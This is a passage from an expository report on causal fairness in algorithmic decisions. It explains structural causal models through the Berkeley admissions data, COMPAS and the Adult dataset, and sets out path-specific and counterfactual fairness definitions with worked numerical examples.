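# Causal fairness with structural causal models: pathways of discrimination, protected attributes as confounders, and the fair causal variational autoencoder

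## Structural causal models and what they add to the question of discrimination

Causal fairness is the branch of algorithmic fairness research that treats discrimination as a matter of cause and effect. It starts with a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Most older fairness measures compare the decisions that different groups receive, while researchers in causal fairness ask how the attribute affected those decisions. For example, an employer may have considered the attribute directly, or it may have affected a person's schooling, which the employer then considered. The methods apply equally to decisions made by a human committee and by a trained prediction model. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) stress that a causal approach requires not only data but also knowledge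 of how the world produces the data, written down as a causal model.

### The Berkeley admissions

The field's standard example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, and in 1975 Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell published an analysis of the figures in *Science*. Most later work uses a smaller dataset, for the six largest departments only, which comes with the statistics language R. According to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, it covers 4,526 applicants. Of 2,691 men, 1,198 got in (44.5%), and of 1,835 women, 557 did (30.4%). (The 45.5% for men in Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, looks like a slip.) Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, break the total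 down by department:

| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 14 points lower, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. It arose from where they applied. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants, compared with only 7% of the women. Freedman and colleagues recomputed the overall rates as if both sexes had applied to the departments in the same proportions, and got 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that four-point advantage comes from department A, the only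 department where a test in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) is reported to show a significant difference in women's favour.

Bickel and his co-authors concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination, but they wrote that upbringing and education had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. As Loftus and colleagues observe, the outcome can be judged unfair on that ground alone. Whether departments treated men and women differently is therefore a separate question from whether the university should be held responsible for a gap that arises through the choice of department. Keeping the two questions apart requires a notation that represents the direct path from sex to admission separately from the path through choice of department.

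### Equations and arrows

A structural causal model has four parts: a set of background variables U, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained; a set of observed variables V; a probability distribution over U; and a set of functions, one for each observed variable. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and background term. To sample a person from the population, we draw their background terms from the distribution and then apply the functions in causal order.

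For Berkeley, let A be the applicant's sex (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), D the department and Y the decision (1 for admission). The equations are

A = f_A(U_A)

D = f_D(A, U_D)

Y = f_Y(A, D, U_Y)

with U_A, U_D and U_Y independent of each other. Each equation is an assignment, to be read from right to left: changing D may change Y, but changing Y does nothing to D.

The causal graph shows the same model without its functions. It has one node per observed variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here A → D, D → Y and A → Y. Department is a mediator, a variable on a causal pathway from the protected attribute to the outcome. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. An arrow means that an effect is possible, not that it exists, since the function may ignore that input. As Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point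 out in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, the strong assumptions are the missing arrows. The Berkeley graph has no hidden common cause of department and decision, an omission that matters a great deal later.

Plečko and Bareinboim also give a version with numbers. They reduce the departments to two groups, sciences (D = 1) and arts and humanities (D = 0), and let each background term be a random number between 0 and 1:

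A = 1 if U_A < 0.5

D = 1 if U_D < 0.5 + λA

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + αA + βD

α is the direct advantage of being a man, β is the advantage of applying to the sciences, and λ is men's extra probability of applying there. Men get in at the rate 0.1 + α + β(0.5 + λ) and women at the rate 0.1 + 0.5β, so the gap is α + λβ, where α comes from the direct route and λβ from the route through department. If committees ignore sex, α = 0, but β = 0.7 and λ = 0.2 still give a gap of 0.14, as at Berkeley.

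### Seeing, doing and asking what would have happened

We can use such a model to answer three kinds of question. An observational question is about people as they are, such as what share of the women who applied to department A were admitted. An interventional question is about the effect of an action, such as what share of women would be admitted if all of them applied to department A. To answer it, we replace the equation for D with one that sets D to department A's code, leave every other equation unchanged, and recompute. This replacement is called the do-operation, and the resulting distribution is written P(Y | do(D = d)) to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | D = d). On the graph, the do-operation removes every arrow into D.

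Observing a treatment's value and setting it by intervention give different results whenever there is a confounder. Loftus and colleagues show this with a linear model of a confounder C, a treatment T and an outcome Y. With every coefficient set to 1, the model is C = U_C, T = C + U_T, Y = T + C + U_Y, where the background terms U_C, U_T and U_Y are standard normal variables. Among people who happen to have T = 2, C averages 1, because a high T is partly a sign of a high C, and so Y averages 3. If someone sets T to 2 for the whole population, C still averages 0 and Y averages 2. The first average is higher by 1 because T and C are correlated, and no intervention on T would produce that extra amount.

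A counterfactual question is about what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different, such as whether this woman would have been admitted if she had been a man. Answering it takes three steps. Suppose a department rates applications by the equation Y = 60 + 8A + U_Y, and a woman (A = 0) has a rating of 71.

1. Infer her background term from what happened: 71 = 60 + 0 + U_Y, so U_Y = 11.
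2. Change the attribute: set A = 1.
3. Recompute with the same background term: 60 + 8 + 11 = 79.

An intervention alone would have given only the average rating under A = 1, which is 68 if U_Y averages zero. The 11 points make the answer specific to her. If there are mediators, one infers a background term for each and recomputes the mediators in causal order. Chiappa and Gillam do this in a longer linear model, switching the attribute on some links and keeping its original value on others, which is the idea behind path-specific effects.

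With yes-or-no variables, the facts seldom determine the background terms exactly, so the answer is a probability. Take a woman in the numerical Berkeley model (α = 0, β = 0.7, λ = 0.2) whom an arts department rejected. Since she chose arts, U_D is at least 0.5, and since she was rejected, U_Y is at least 0.1. As a man, she would have applied to the sciences if U_D were below 0.7, which has probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The sciences would then have admitted her if U_Y were below 0.8, which has probability 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The probability that she would have been admitted as a man is the product, about 31%. All of it comes from the different choice of department, because she would still have been rejected as a man if she had applied to arts.

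### What selection rates and error rates leave open

Purely statistical fairness criteria use only the observed distribution. Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, requires that a decision be equally common in each group. Equalised odds, or equal error rates, requires that predictions be right equally often in each group among people with the same true outcome, such as those who will repay a loan. Calibration requires that a given prediction come true equally often in each group. These criteria conflict, as the dispute over COMPAS, a score that rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, showed. The news organisation ProPublica called the score racially biased because its error rates were unequal, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was calibrated. Loftus and colleagues cite proofs that no score can be calibrated and have equal error rates except in special cases, such as perfect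 prediction or groups with the same underlying rates.

Choosing one criterion would not settle much, because none of them identifies the causal path that produces a disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs' experts propose α = 0.14 and β = 0, so that sex affects the decision directly and department has no effect. This model also produces a 14-point gap, so the gap alone cannot distinguish it from the model with α = 0. The full data could distinguish them, because the selection rates are 59% and 45% in one model and 24% and 10% in the other, and splitting the applicants by department would reveal the direct effect.

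Tests based on error rates have a harder version of the problem. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) constructed two scenarios, restated here in terms of loans. In the first, group membership is correlated with repayment, and a person's financial record reflects only whether they will repay, so the most accurate score adds a bonus or penalty for the group to the record. In the second, group membership affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score is income. Only the first score takes group membership as an input, yet the joint distribution of outcome, attribute and score is identical in the two scenarios. Both scores fail the test of equal error rates, and any other test that uses only those three quantities must give the same result for both.

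Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, used this example to prove that no criterion based on the observed distribution can in general determine whether the attribute reaches the best predictor by a route that nobody has accepted as legitimate. They note that the two graphs can yield the same data only if some effects cancel exactly, which a common assumption called faithfulness rules out. But they argue that cancellation is to be expected in predictors, since people design them.

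### The same admissions data from two different committees

There is reason to doubt the Berkeley verdict even without exact cancellation within the committee's rule. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that comparing men and women within a department is misleading if an unrecorded factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. His example was state of residence. Technical preparation could have the same effect, as the following invented figures show. In these figures, half of the men and half of the women are well prepared, but the data do not include preparation.

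| Department | Sex | Share of that sex applying | Well prepared | Admitted if well prepared | Admitted if not | Admitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Men | 80% | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Easier | Women | 20% | 90% | 65% | 15% | 60% |
| Harder | Men | 20% | 10% | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Harder | Women | 80% | 40% | 50% | 0% | 20% |

At one hypothetical university, both departments lower every woman's chance of admission by 15 percentage points, but the women who apply to each are better prepared than the men, by exactly enough to make the department's admission rates equal. At a second university, preparation has no effect, and the departments admit 60% and 20% of applicants regardless of sex. Men and women apply to each department in the same shares as at the first university. The records of sex, department and decision therefore have the same distribution at both universities,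 with overall admission rates of 52% for men and 28% for women. Only the do-operation distinguishes the two. If everyone were made to apply to the easier department, the first university would admit 55% of men and 40% of women, while the second would admit 60% of each.

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, asked what the real figures can establish if there may be a hidden confounder of this kind. They derived a test that adds two numbers for each department. The first is the proportion of men who both applied there and were admitted, or the same proportion of women, whichever is larger. The second is calculated the same way for those who applied there and were rejected. If the sum exceeds 1 for any department, then, given their other assumptions, any model that fits the data must include a direct arrow from sex to decision. The sum never exceeded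 1 in a million draws from the range of distributions compatible with the Berkeley counts. The researchers concluded that whether Berkeley was fair is "undecidable" from these data.

The difficulty may be even greater than that. The largest sum in the six departments is 0.32, for department C. The sums would have stayed below 1 even if every department had admitted all of its male applicants and rejected all of its female applicants, because no department attracted a large enough share of both sexes. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the real university from the fact that it passes the test.

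The problem can remain even without hidden confounders, as in a model by Bhadane and colleagues where sex affects every decision but outcome rates are the same for both sexes. For example, a department might send each file at random to one of two readers. One admits every man and no woman, and the other admits every woman and no man. Half of each sex gets in, just as if the department had ignored sex and tossed a coin. The average direct effect is zero, so even an experiment that randomly changed the sex stated on the forms would find a 50% admission rate for both. But with the two readers, every applicant would have had the opposite result had they been of the other sex, while with the coin no result would have changed. Anyone who knew which reader had handled each file could tell the two departments apart.

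## Drawing the causal graph and placing the protected attribute in it

Researchers still disagree about the Berkeley graph, which has only three variables, and a lender or court may have data on dozens. To draw a full causal graph, an analyst must decide for every pair of variables whether one directly affects the other, in which direction, and whether the two have a common cause outside the data. Ten variables make 45 pairs and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs without cycles (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025, *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*).

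### The standard fairness model

Plečko and Bareinboim reduce this work with a template called the standard fairness model. The analyst sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute A, the confounders C, the mediators M and the outcome Y. (Their letters are X, Z, W and Y.) Here a confounder is any variable that may be correlated with A but that A does not affect. Arrows run from A and C to both M and Y, and from M to Y. A dashed, double-headed arrow between A and C represents hidden common causes of the two.

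One example is COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where non-white defendants were 9 percentage points more likely than white defendants to receive a high-risk classification. Age and sex go into C, the confounders. Juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge go into M, the mediators. The analyst does not need to decide how the variables within a group affect one another, such as whether juvenile offences affect the later charge. Arrows can be drawn without a cycle in 25 ways among the three mediators and 3 ways among the two confounders, so one template covers 75 graphs. The template is enough to divide the 9-point gap into a direct effect of race, an effect through the criminal record, and a remainder due to age and sex. But an analyst who considers the route through juvenile offences unfair and the route through the current charge fair has to draw the arrows inside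 M.

The template still rests on strong assumptions. A must not affect anything in C, and A and C are the only groups that may share hidden common causes. For instance, nothing unmeasured may affect both the mediators and the outcome. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood could raise both a resident's count of prior offences and the chance of a new arrest, so a study of rearrest without data on policing would break this rule. In the Berkeley case, C is empty and M contains only the department, so the rule excludes hidden factors such as the technical preparation in the invented example above.

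Classifying the variables can be contentious too. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder, and Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, likewise suppose that ethnicity and neighbourhood share an earlier cause. But if landlords turn people away because of their race, race affects where people live, and postcode is a mediator. Suppose that two groups' loan approval rates differ by 10 percentage points overall and by 4 points within every postcode. If postcode is a mediator, race has an effect of 10 points, 6 of them through residence, but if postcode is a confounder, the same data imply an effect of 4 points, and the other 6 are due to a historical correlation.

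Timing helps with some of these cases. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, a review of health research, suggests that socioeconomic position at birth may be a confounder because of earlier social and historical processes. Studies frequently measure socioeconomic position in adulthood, by which time race could have affected it.

### The protected attribute as a root

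Most graphs in the field make the protected attribute a root. It has no causes in the graph and shares no hidden cause with any other variable, so no double-headed arrow points to it. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, call this ancestral closure. The reasons for it are moral as well as technical. If the graph included the mother's race as a cause of the applicant's race, and only the applicant's race were protected, a lender could discriminate by the mother's race and still pass a fairness test.

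When the attribute is a root and the background terms are independent, the model satisfies ignorability, written X(a) ⊥ A. Here X(a) stands for the features a person would have had if their attribute had been a, and the formula means that these features are independent of the attribute the person actually has. Researchers normally rely on this property in randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the treatment.

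Fawkes and colleagues apply ignorability to a dataset of American law students that includes college grades and admission-test scores. It implies that the men in the dataset, had they been born female, would have had the same distribution of grades and scores as the women. It also implies that every one of them would still have gone to college and taken the test. In the 1950s, most male students almost certainly would not have done so had they been born female.

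Sex at birth is close to random in the whole population, so it is reasonable to make it a root of the graph there. This placement becomes a problem when a dataset covers only part of the population, as in the following invented example. Talent U takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often among people with and without a certain disability. The disability (A = 1) reduces the hours a person can study, and the test score is 50 + 10U − 10A. Only people who score at least 60 apply to law school.

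| | U = 0 | U = 1 | U = 2 | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 50 | 60 | 70 | U = 1 and U = 2 |
| Disabled | 40 | 50 | 60 | U = 2 only |

Disability and talent are independent in the population but dependent among applicants, because every disabled applicant has U = 2, compared with half of the others. The disabled applicants all scored 60. An analyst who sees only the applicants and makes disability a root must conclude that they would have averaged 65 without the disability, because the other applicants did. The correct average is 70. Fawkes and colleagues make the same point without numbers, writing that a predictor that is fair according to such a model treats an exceptional disabled candidate as an average one.

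To show this on the graph, we add a selection node S with an arrow from the score. Disability and talent both affect S through the score, so restricting the data to S = 1 makes them correlated. The double-headed arrow of the standard fairness model does not capture this correlation, because it links A to measured confounders rather than to the background term of the score.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that a root model can still give the right counterfactuals only if switching the attribute multiplies everyone's chance of selection by the same factor, the ratio of the two groups' selection rates. In the example, a third of disabled people and two thirds of the others apply, so removing the disability would have to double each disabled person's chance. The condition fails because those with U = 2 already have a chance of 1, which cannot double.

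The same arithmetic rules out root models for sex in the Adult dataset, one of the most used in fairness research. Its 48,842 records come from the 1994 US census database and are used to predict who earns more than $50,000. Women entered the dataset at about 0.48 times the rate of men. The dataset includes everyone in the census records who met fixed conditions, such as working more than zero hours and earning over $100, so a woman who met them had a probability of 1 of being included. For a root model to hold, she would have needed a probability of about 2.1 as a man, which is impossible. The proof assumes only that sex is as good as random in the whole population.

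A dataset can still be unsafe without such an obvious violation. Fawkes and colleagues ask the analyst to argue that the data cover the whole population, that selection was random, or that the effects of selection happen to cancel exactly, which is hard to defend.

They leave race out of their proofs because a child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race to the graph moves the same correlations back one generation. An analyst should therefore draw at least the double-headed arrow for race.

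The root model can't be defended by supposing that the attribute changes only at the moment of application, because grades and test scores are already fixed by then and no effect should run through them. An analyst who draws an arrow from sex to grades is assuming that sex is changed at birth or soon after.

### Whether race or sex can be a cause

In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which Regoli and colleagues quote, an American court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had remained the same". Some statisticians doubt that this question has an answer. Paul Holland's 1986 slogan was "no causation without manipulation". He defined an effect as the difference between what happens to a unit under a treatment and what would have happened to it without the treatment, so it must be possible for the unit to be either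 treated or untreated.

A patient can take a drug or not take it and remain the same unit. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sets out the view that a person whose race changed at 23 would also need a different childhood, and so would no longer be the same unit. On this view, a researcher also could not hold the person's education or manner constant, because both came after the supposed treatment. An analyst who accepts Holland's definition may report that outcomes differ by race among people with similar records, but must call the difference an association.

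The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had confused a practical problem with a theoretical one. A structural causal model can define an effect that no experiment could measure, because its equations give a value for Y under do(A = 1) whether or not anyone could carry out the change. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, also accept effects of immutable attributes, which their model requires because it has arrows from the protected attribute to both treatment and outcome. This position permits the boldest claims, which are about what a person's whole life would have been like had the attribute been different, and which depend entirely on the equations.

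James Greiner and Donald Rubin satisfied Holland's rule by making the decision-maker the unit and the candidate's perceived race the treatment. Experimenters can manipulate perceived race, for example by sending employers the same résumé under the name Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. An analyst can then claim that the racial signal changed these employers' decisions about this résumé. The claim does not cover how the candidate came to have that résumé, and Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach requires a "willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this approach the predominant view in the causal inference literature, which commonly equates the effect of perceived race with what lawyers call disparate treatment.

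The graph still depends on when the perception occurs. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, in which the government's expert used 20,059 traffic-stop records to estimate the effect of being Latino on whether a stop ended in a warning, a citation or an arrest. The judge objected that the expert had not controlled for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the officer. But an officer sees the driver before that behaviour occurs, and may provoke it. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, the behaviour is therefore a possible mediator, and controlling for it could hide part of the effect.

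Another proposal avoids changing race as a whole. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which a researcher can change separately, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. The researcher can then claim an effect of dialect, for example, but must argue separately about how much that effect reveals about race.

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, reinterpreted a common calculation in health research, the comparison of racial groups after adjusting for socioeconomic status early in life. Under certain assumptions, the remaining difference is the inequality that would persist if the groups had the same distribution of early status, an interpretation that doesn't require imagining a change of race. If a 10-point gap in the rate of some illness shrinks to 4 after adjustment, the analyst may claim that equalising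 early status would remove 6 points. They also discuss a stronger interpretation, as a joint effect of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context, which requires that all of these be manipulable at least in principle.

Kohler-Hausmann's own objection would stand even if manipulation were easy. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy wears white make-up and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. The make-up changes the signs of race, but on the constructivist view she defends, race itself is a system of social meanings that grew out of slavery, segregation and other institutions. Those meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a candidate. For example, an employer may value a black applicant's high-school diploma less because of what the employer knows or assumes about schools in black neighbourhoods,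 so two formally equal résumés can mean different things to that employer.

She still regards résumé experiments as important evidence. She thinks they reveal discrimination because we already believe that people with these credentials deserve the same response. In her view, the experiments don't isolate race from everything else. An analyst can report that employers treated formally equal candidates differently, but needs a moral argument to call that discrimination.

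Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the graph itself. Structural causal models assume modularity, which means that any equation can be replaced without changing the others. They argue that this fails when a supposed effect is part of what the attribute is. Sunday Mass, for example, is one of the practices that make up Catholicism, not an effect of it. If all Catholics moved their worship to Saturday at a synagogue, the word "Catholic" would no longer refer to the same thing. Similarly, they argue, the fact that mostly men apply to study mathematics is part of what sex means in our society. If an analyst sets department choice to be equal for everyone, there is no reason to expect the sex node to affect admissions as it did before.

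Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that a committee that rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but that rejecting women is a different kind of wrong, because sex also determines how people are treated in so many other places. On this view, the indirect effects of sex explain why the direct effect matters, so separating them removes the reason for measuring the direct effect. They would have analysts first draw a diagram of what constitutes a category such as sex, as a basis for debating which practices are fair.

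The modularity objection is much stronger against some counterfactuals than others. Changing the sex on one application does not alter what mathematics means to anyone, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that changes to single individuals are easy to imagine. "This committee would have admitted her had the form said male" is therefore still a meaningful claim, although they would deny that it settles whether the committee discriminated. Claims about the gap that would remain if women everywhere applied to the sciences as often as men are much less secure, because committees might behave differently in such a society. Kohler-Hausmann raises this problem for VanderWeele and Robinson's reading, since race might not have the same relation to health if black and white families had the same socioeconomic position. That reading is safer for a modest change in early socioeconomic status than for complete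 equality.

### When the graph is in doubt

Experts can usually agree on some arrows, for example that a conviction does not affect a person's age, but disagree about others. A causal discovery algorithm can propose the rest from the data, but correlations often don't determine which way an arrow points. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and no amount of observational data can distinguish them without further assumptions.

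Valério and colleagues therefore audit a classifier against many graphs at once:

1. The analyst states constraints, such as which variables come first.
2. A discovery algorithm runs on many random resamples of the data (100 in most of their experiments), and the analyst keeps every graph that it leaves open.
3. The analyst fits equations to each graph and computes what each person's features would have been with the attribute switched.
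4. The classifier makes predictions from the altered features, and the analyst counts how many predictions change under each graph.

They also measure how far the graphs disagree. If a share p of the graphs contains a given arrow, that arrow's entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). They average this entropy over the arrows and scale it so that 0 means all the graphs agree and 1 means every arrow appears in half of them.

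Their first test used 1,000 simulated people with a binary attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. These are the results for a logistic regression classifier, with 95% ranges across the graphs:

| Constraint | Entropy | Negative predictions that turn positive when A changes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 21% (0–60%) |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.37 | 58% (50–67%) |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.54 | 0.4% (0–7%) |
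| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.83 | 18% (0–59%) |

Every row uses the same data and classifier, yet the classifier looks very unfair under one constraint and almost perfectly fair under another. The range is fairly narrow in both cases, so an analyst who wrongly forbade the arrow from A to X₁ could not detect the mistake from the range's width.

For the COMPAS data, they required race, age and sex to come before the criminal record in the causal graph, and allowed no arrows among the three. They trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. When they changed white defendants' race to black, between 27% and 42% of the predictions of no reoffending reversed, depending on the classifier. When they changed black defendants' race to white, between 28% and 39% of the predictions of reoffending reversed. For each classifier, these percentages varied by at most 5 points across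 the graphs.

On Adult, they found little sign of discrimination and high uncertainty without constraints, but unfairness to women with high confidence once sex, race, age and native country had to come first. Yet the entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67, so the graphs disagreed more even as the verdict became firmer. (The paper lists 29 distinct classes of graph for this run, which must be an error, since it used only ten resamples.)

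This confidence is limited because the ranges cover only disagreement about arrows between measured variables. The method assumes that there are no hidden variables and no selection. For the Adult dataset, Fawkes and colleagues ruled out every model that makes sex a root with independent background terms, but the constrained audit used only models of that kind. COMPAS is a selected sample, since it covers only people who had entered the criminal justice system. The audit's constraints for COMPAS also make race independent of age and sex, whereas Plečko and Bareinboim allow race to be correlated with both. Running an audit over many graphs is still better than trusting one, provided that the rival graphs include those that could contradict the analyst's conclusion.

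### What to record about the graph

A reader can check an analysis only if the analyst writes down the judgements behind the graph, including who made them and on what evidence. Here is a short record for the six-department Berkeley data:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Sex, as the admissions data record it |
| When the switch occurs | For the direct effect, when the committee reads the file; for the effect through department, before the applicant chooses one |
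| Confounders | None measured |
| Mediators | Department |
| Doubtful missing arrows | Hidden common causes of department and decision, such as state of residence or technical preparation |
| Selection | Only people who applied, and only to the six largest departments; sex may have affected both |
| Rival graph | Preparation affects both department and decision |
| Result under the rival graph | The data no longer determine the direct effect |

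## Choosing which causal pathways count as discrimination

An analyst who has drawn the graph must still decide which routes from the protected attribute to the decision are unfair. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and an invented hiring case shows how far they differ. A construction company scores its applicants on sex A (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), an exam mark Q, years of club rugby R and a fitness test F:

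R = 3A + U_R

F = 50 + 10A + 2R + U_F

Y = Q + 4A + 2R + 0.5F

Sex has no effect on the exam mark. Men have played three more years of rugby on average, rugby improves fitness, and the recruiters like rugby players. Since the equations are linear, the effect along a pathway is the product of the coefficients on its arrows:

| Pathway | Points a man gains |
|---|---|
| Sex → score | 4 |
| Sex → rugby → score | 3 × 2 = 6 |
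| Sex → fitness → score | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Sex → rugby → fitness → score | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 |
| All four | 18 |

A woman with an exam mark of 20, two years of rugby and a fitness result of 60 has a score of 20 + 4 + 30 = 54. Her background terms are U_R = 2 and U_F = 6.

### Direct effects, resolving variables and stand-ins

The narrowest definition prohibits only direct effects. Let Y(a, M(a′)) be the score of a person whom the company treats as having sex a, but whose mediators have the values they would have had under sex a′. There is no direct effect if Y(1, M(0)) and Y(0, M(0)) are equal on average. For our applicant, these scores are 58 and 54, so the company has to remove the term 4A. But men would still gain 14 points through the other pathways, and the company could restore the 4 points by adding 1⅓ points per year of rugby.

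Kilbertus and colleagues give two definitions of discrimination that also cover indirect routes. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute affects it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A score exhibits unresolved discrimination if any pathway runs from the attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable. If the company may treat fitness as resolving, both routes through the test are acceptable, but the company must remove the direct route and the route through the recruiters' preference for rugby players. If no variable is resolving, the company must remove all four routes.

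Their other definition concerns stand-ins for the protected attribute, which they call proxies. A stand-in is a variable that the attribute affects and that, in the analyst's view, should not affect the decision, such as a first name or, here, years of rugby. Kilbertus and colleagues find these easier to reason about than race or sex, because it is clearer what changing them would mean. A score is free of proxy discrimination if

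P(Y | do(R = r)) = P(Y | do(R = r′)) for all r and r′.

Each extra year of rugby adds 2 points directly and 1 point through fitness. Deleting rugby from the formula would leave the second effect in place. To remove both while still using the fitness test, the company must subtract a point per year of rugby, which gives the score Q − R + 0.5F. (The equation places no limit on the direct use of sex, but Kilbertus and colleagues build their predictors only from stand-ins and other features.)

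If fitness is a resolving variable, this correction creates unresolved discrimination, because men now lose 3 points along the route from sex through rugby to the score. That route counts as unresolved discrimination whichever sex it favours. In this example, a linear score can satisfy both definitions only by ignoring both rugby and fitness.

The definitions also differ in which routes they allow by default. Kilbertus and colleagues call the search for unresolved discrimination the sceptic's viewpoint because every route is suspect until someone justifies it. They call the search for stand-ins the benevolent viewpoint, since it accepts any route that nobody has objected to. If nobody has discussed a mediator such as the applicant's school, a sceptic would prohibit the route through it, while a benevolent analyst would allow that route.

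### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that a person's prediction would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every set of features x, every value a of the attribute, every alternative a′ and every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

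The right-hand side comes from the three-step calculation described earlier. As a man, our applicant would have played five years of rugby and got 76 on the fitness test, so her score would have been 20 + 4 + 10 + 38 = 72. The company's rule is therefore unfair to her by the full 18 points.

A predictor is certain to pass if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect. The company could use the exam mark and the background terms. One of these terms, U_F, is how much fitter someone is than their sex and rugby experience would predict, so using it keeps some of the information from the fitness test.

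Removing the protected attribute from the inputs does not have the same result. In an example by Kusner and colleagues, an insurer uses car colour to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. If the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggression, an insurer that knows a customer's race can calculate their aggression as X − A. An insurer that ignores race has to set prices by X, and so overcharges the group that prefers red cars.

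Even a perfectly accurate prediction can violate counterfactual fairness. A prejudiced employer might reject someone because of their race, causing them to default on a loan. A lender who predicted the default would be correct, but the prediction would have been different had the person been of another race. A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds, so the two requirements can conflict.

Silva, one of the paper's authors, later raised a practical objection to ignoring such effects. A business owner who faces prejudice from local customers is more likely to fail, and a loan may leave them in debt. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, suggests that public funds or tax incentives for banks could spread the cost so that it does not fall mainly on the borrower.

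### Choosing the pathways one by one

Counterfactual fairness treats the whole effect of the attribute as unfair. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as the attribute's effect along pathways the analyst has disallowed, and let the analyst set upper and lower limits on the tolerated effect. Their measure is an average over the population, while Chiappa and Gillam's path-specific counterfactual fairness applies to the individual. It requires the decision to be the one the person would have received had their attribute been different along the unfair pathways only.

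Suppose the company considers the direct route from sex to the score unfair, and every effect of the difference in rugby experience, but accepts the remaining difference in fitness. We then switch our applicant's sex on the arrows to the score and to rugby, but not on the arrow to fitness. She would have five years of rugby, a fitness result of 66 and a score of 20 + 4 + 10 + 33 = 67, so the unfair effect is 13 points. If the company had treated fitness as a resolving variable, the unfair effect would have been 10 points, because every route through a resolving variable counts as fair, including the one that reaches fitness through rugby.

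Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, combine most of these definitions in one formula. The analyst makes two choices: a set of pathways π, and a set of facts O about the people concerned. In this report's notation, the effect of switching the attribute from 0 to 1 along π is

PCE_π(1, 0 | o) = P(Y = 1 after switching along π only | O = o) − P(Y = 1 with A = 0 on all pathways | O = o).

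A binary decision is fair if this difference is zero, or at most some tolerance τ in size. If O is empty and π contains all pathways, the difference is the ordinary total effect. If O instead contains the person's attribute and all their features, the definition becomes counterfactual fairness. Wu and colleagues also obtain a definition of discrimination against one individual along indirect pathways only, which they had not found in earlier work.

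The result of a counterfactual fairness test can depend on which facts it conditions on. In the imaginary department with two readers, one admits only men and the other only women. If the records do not include the reader, every applicant had a 50% chance of admission and would have had the same chance as the other sex, so the department passes the test. Kusner and colleagues mention a textbook example by Pearl and co-authors that also conditions on the actual decision. If we add that fact for the department, we know that every decision would have been reversed had the applicant been of the other sex.

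This is how the definitions treat the company's four pathways:

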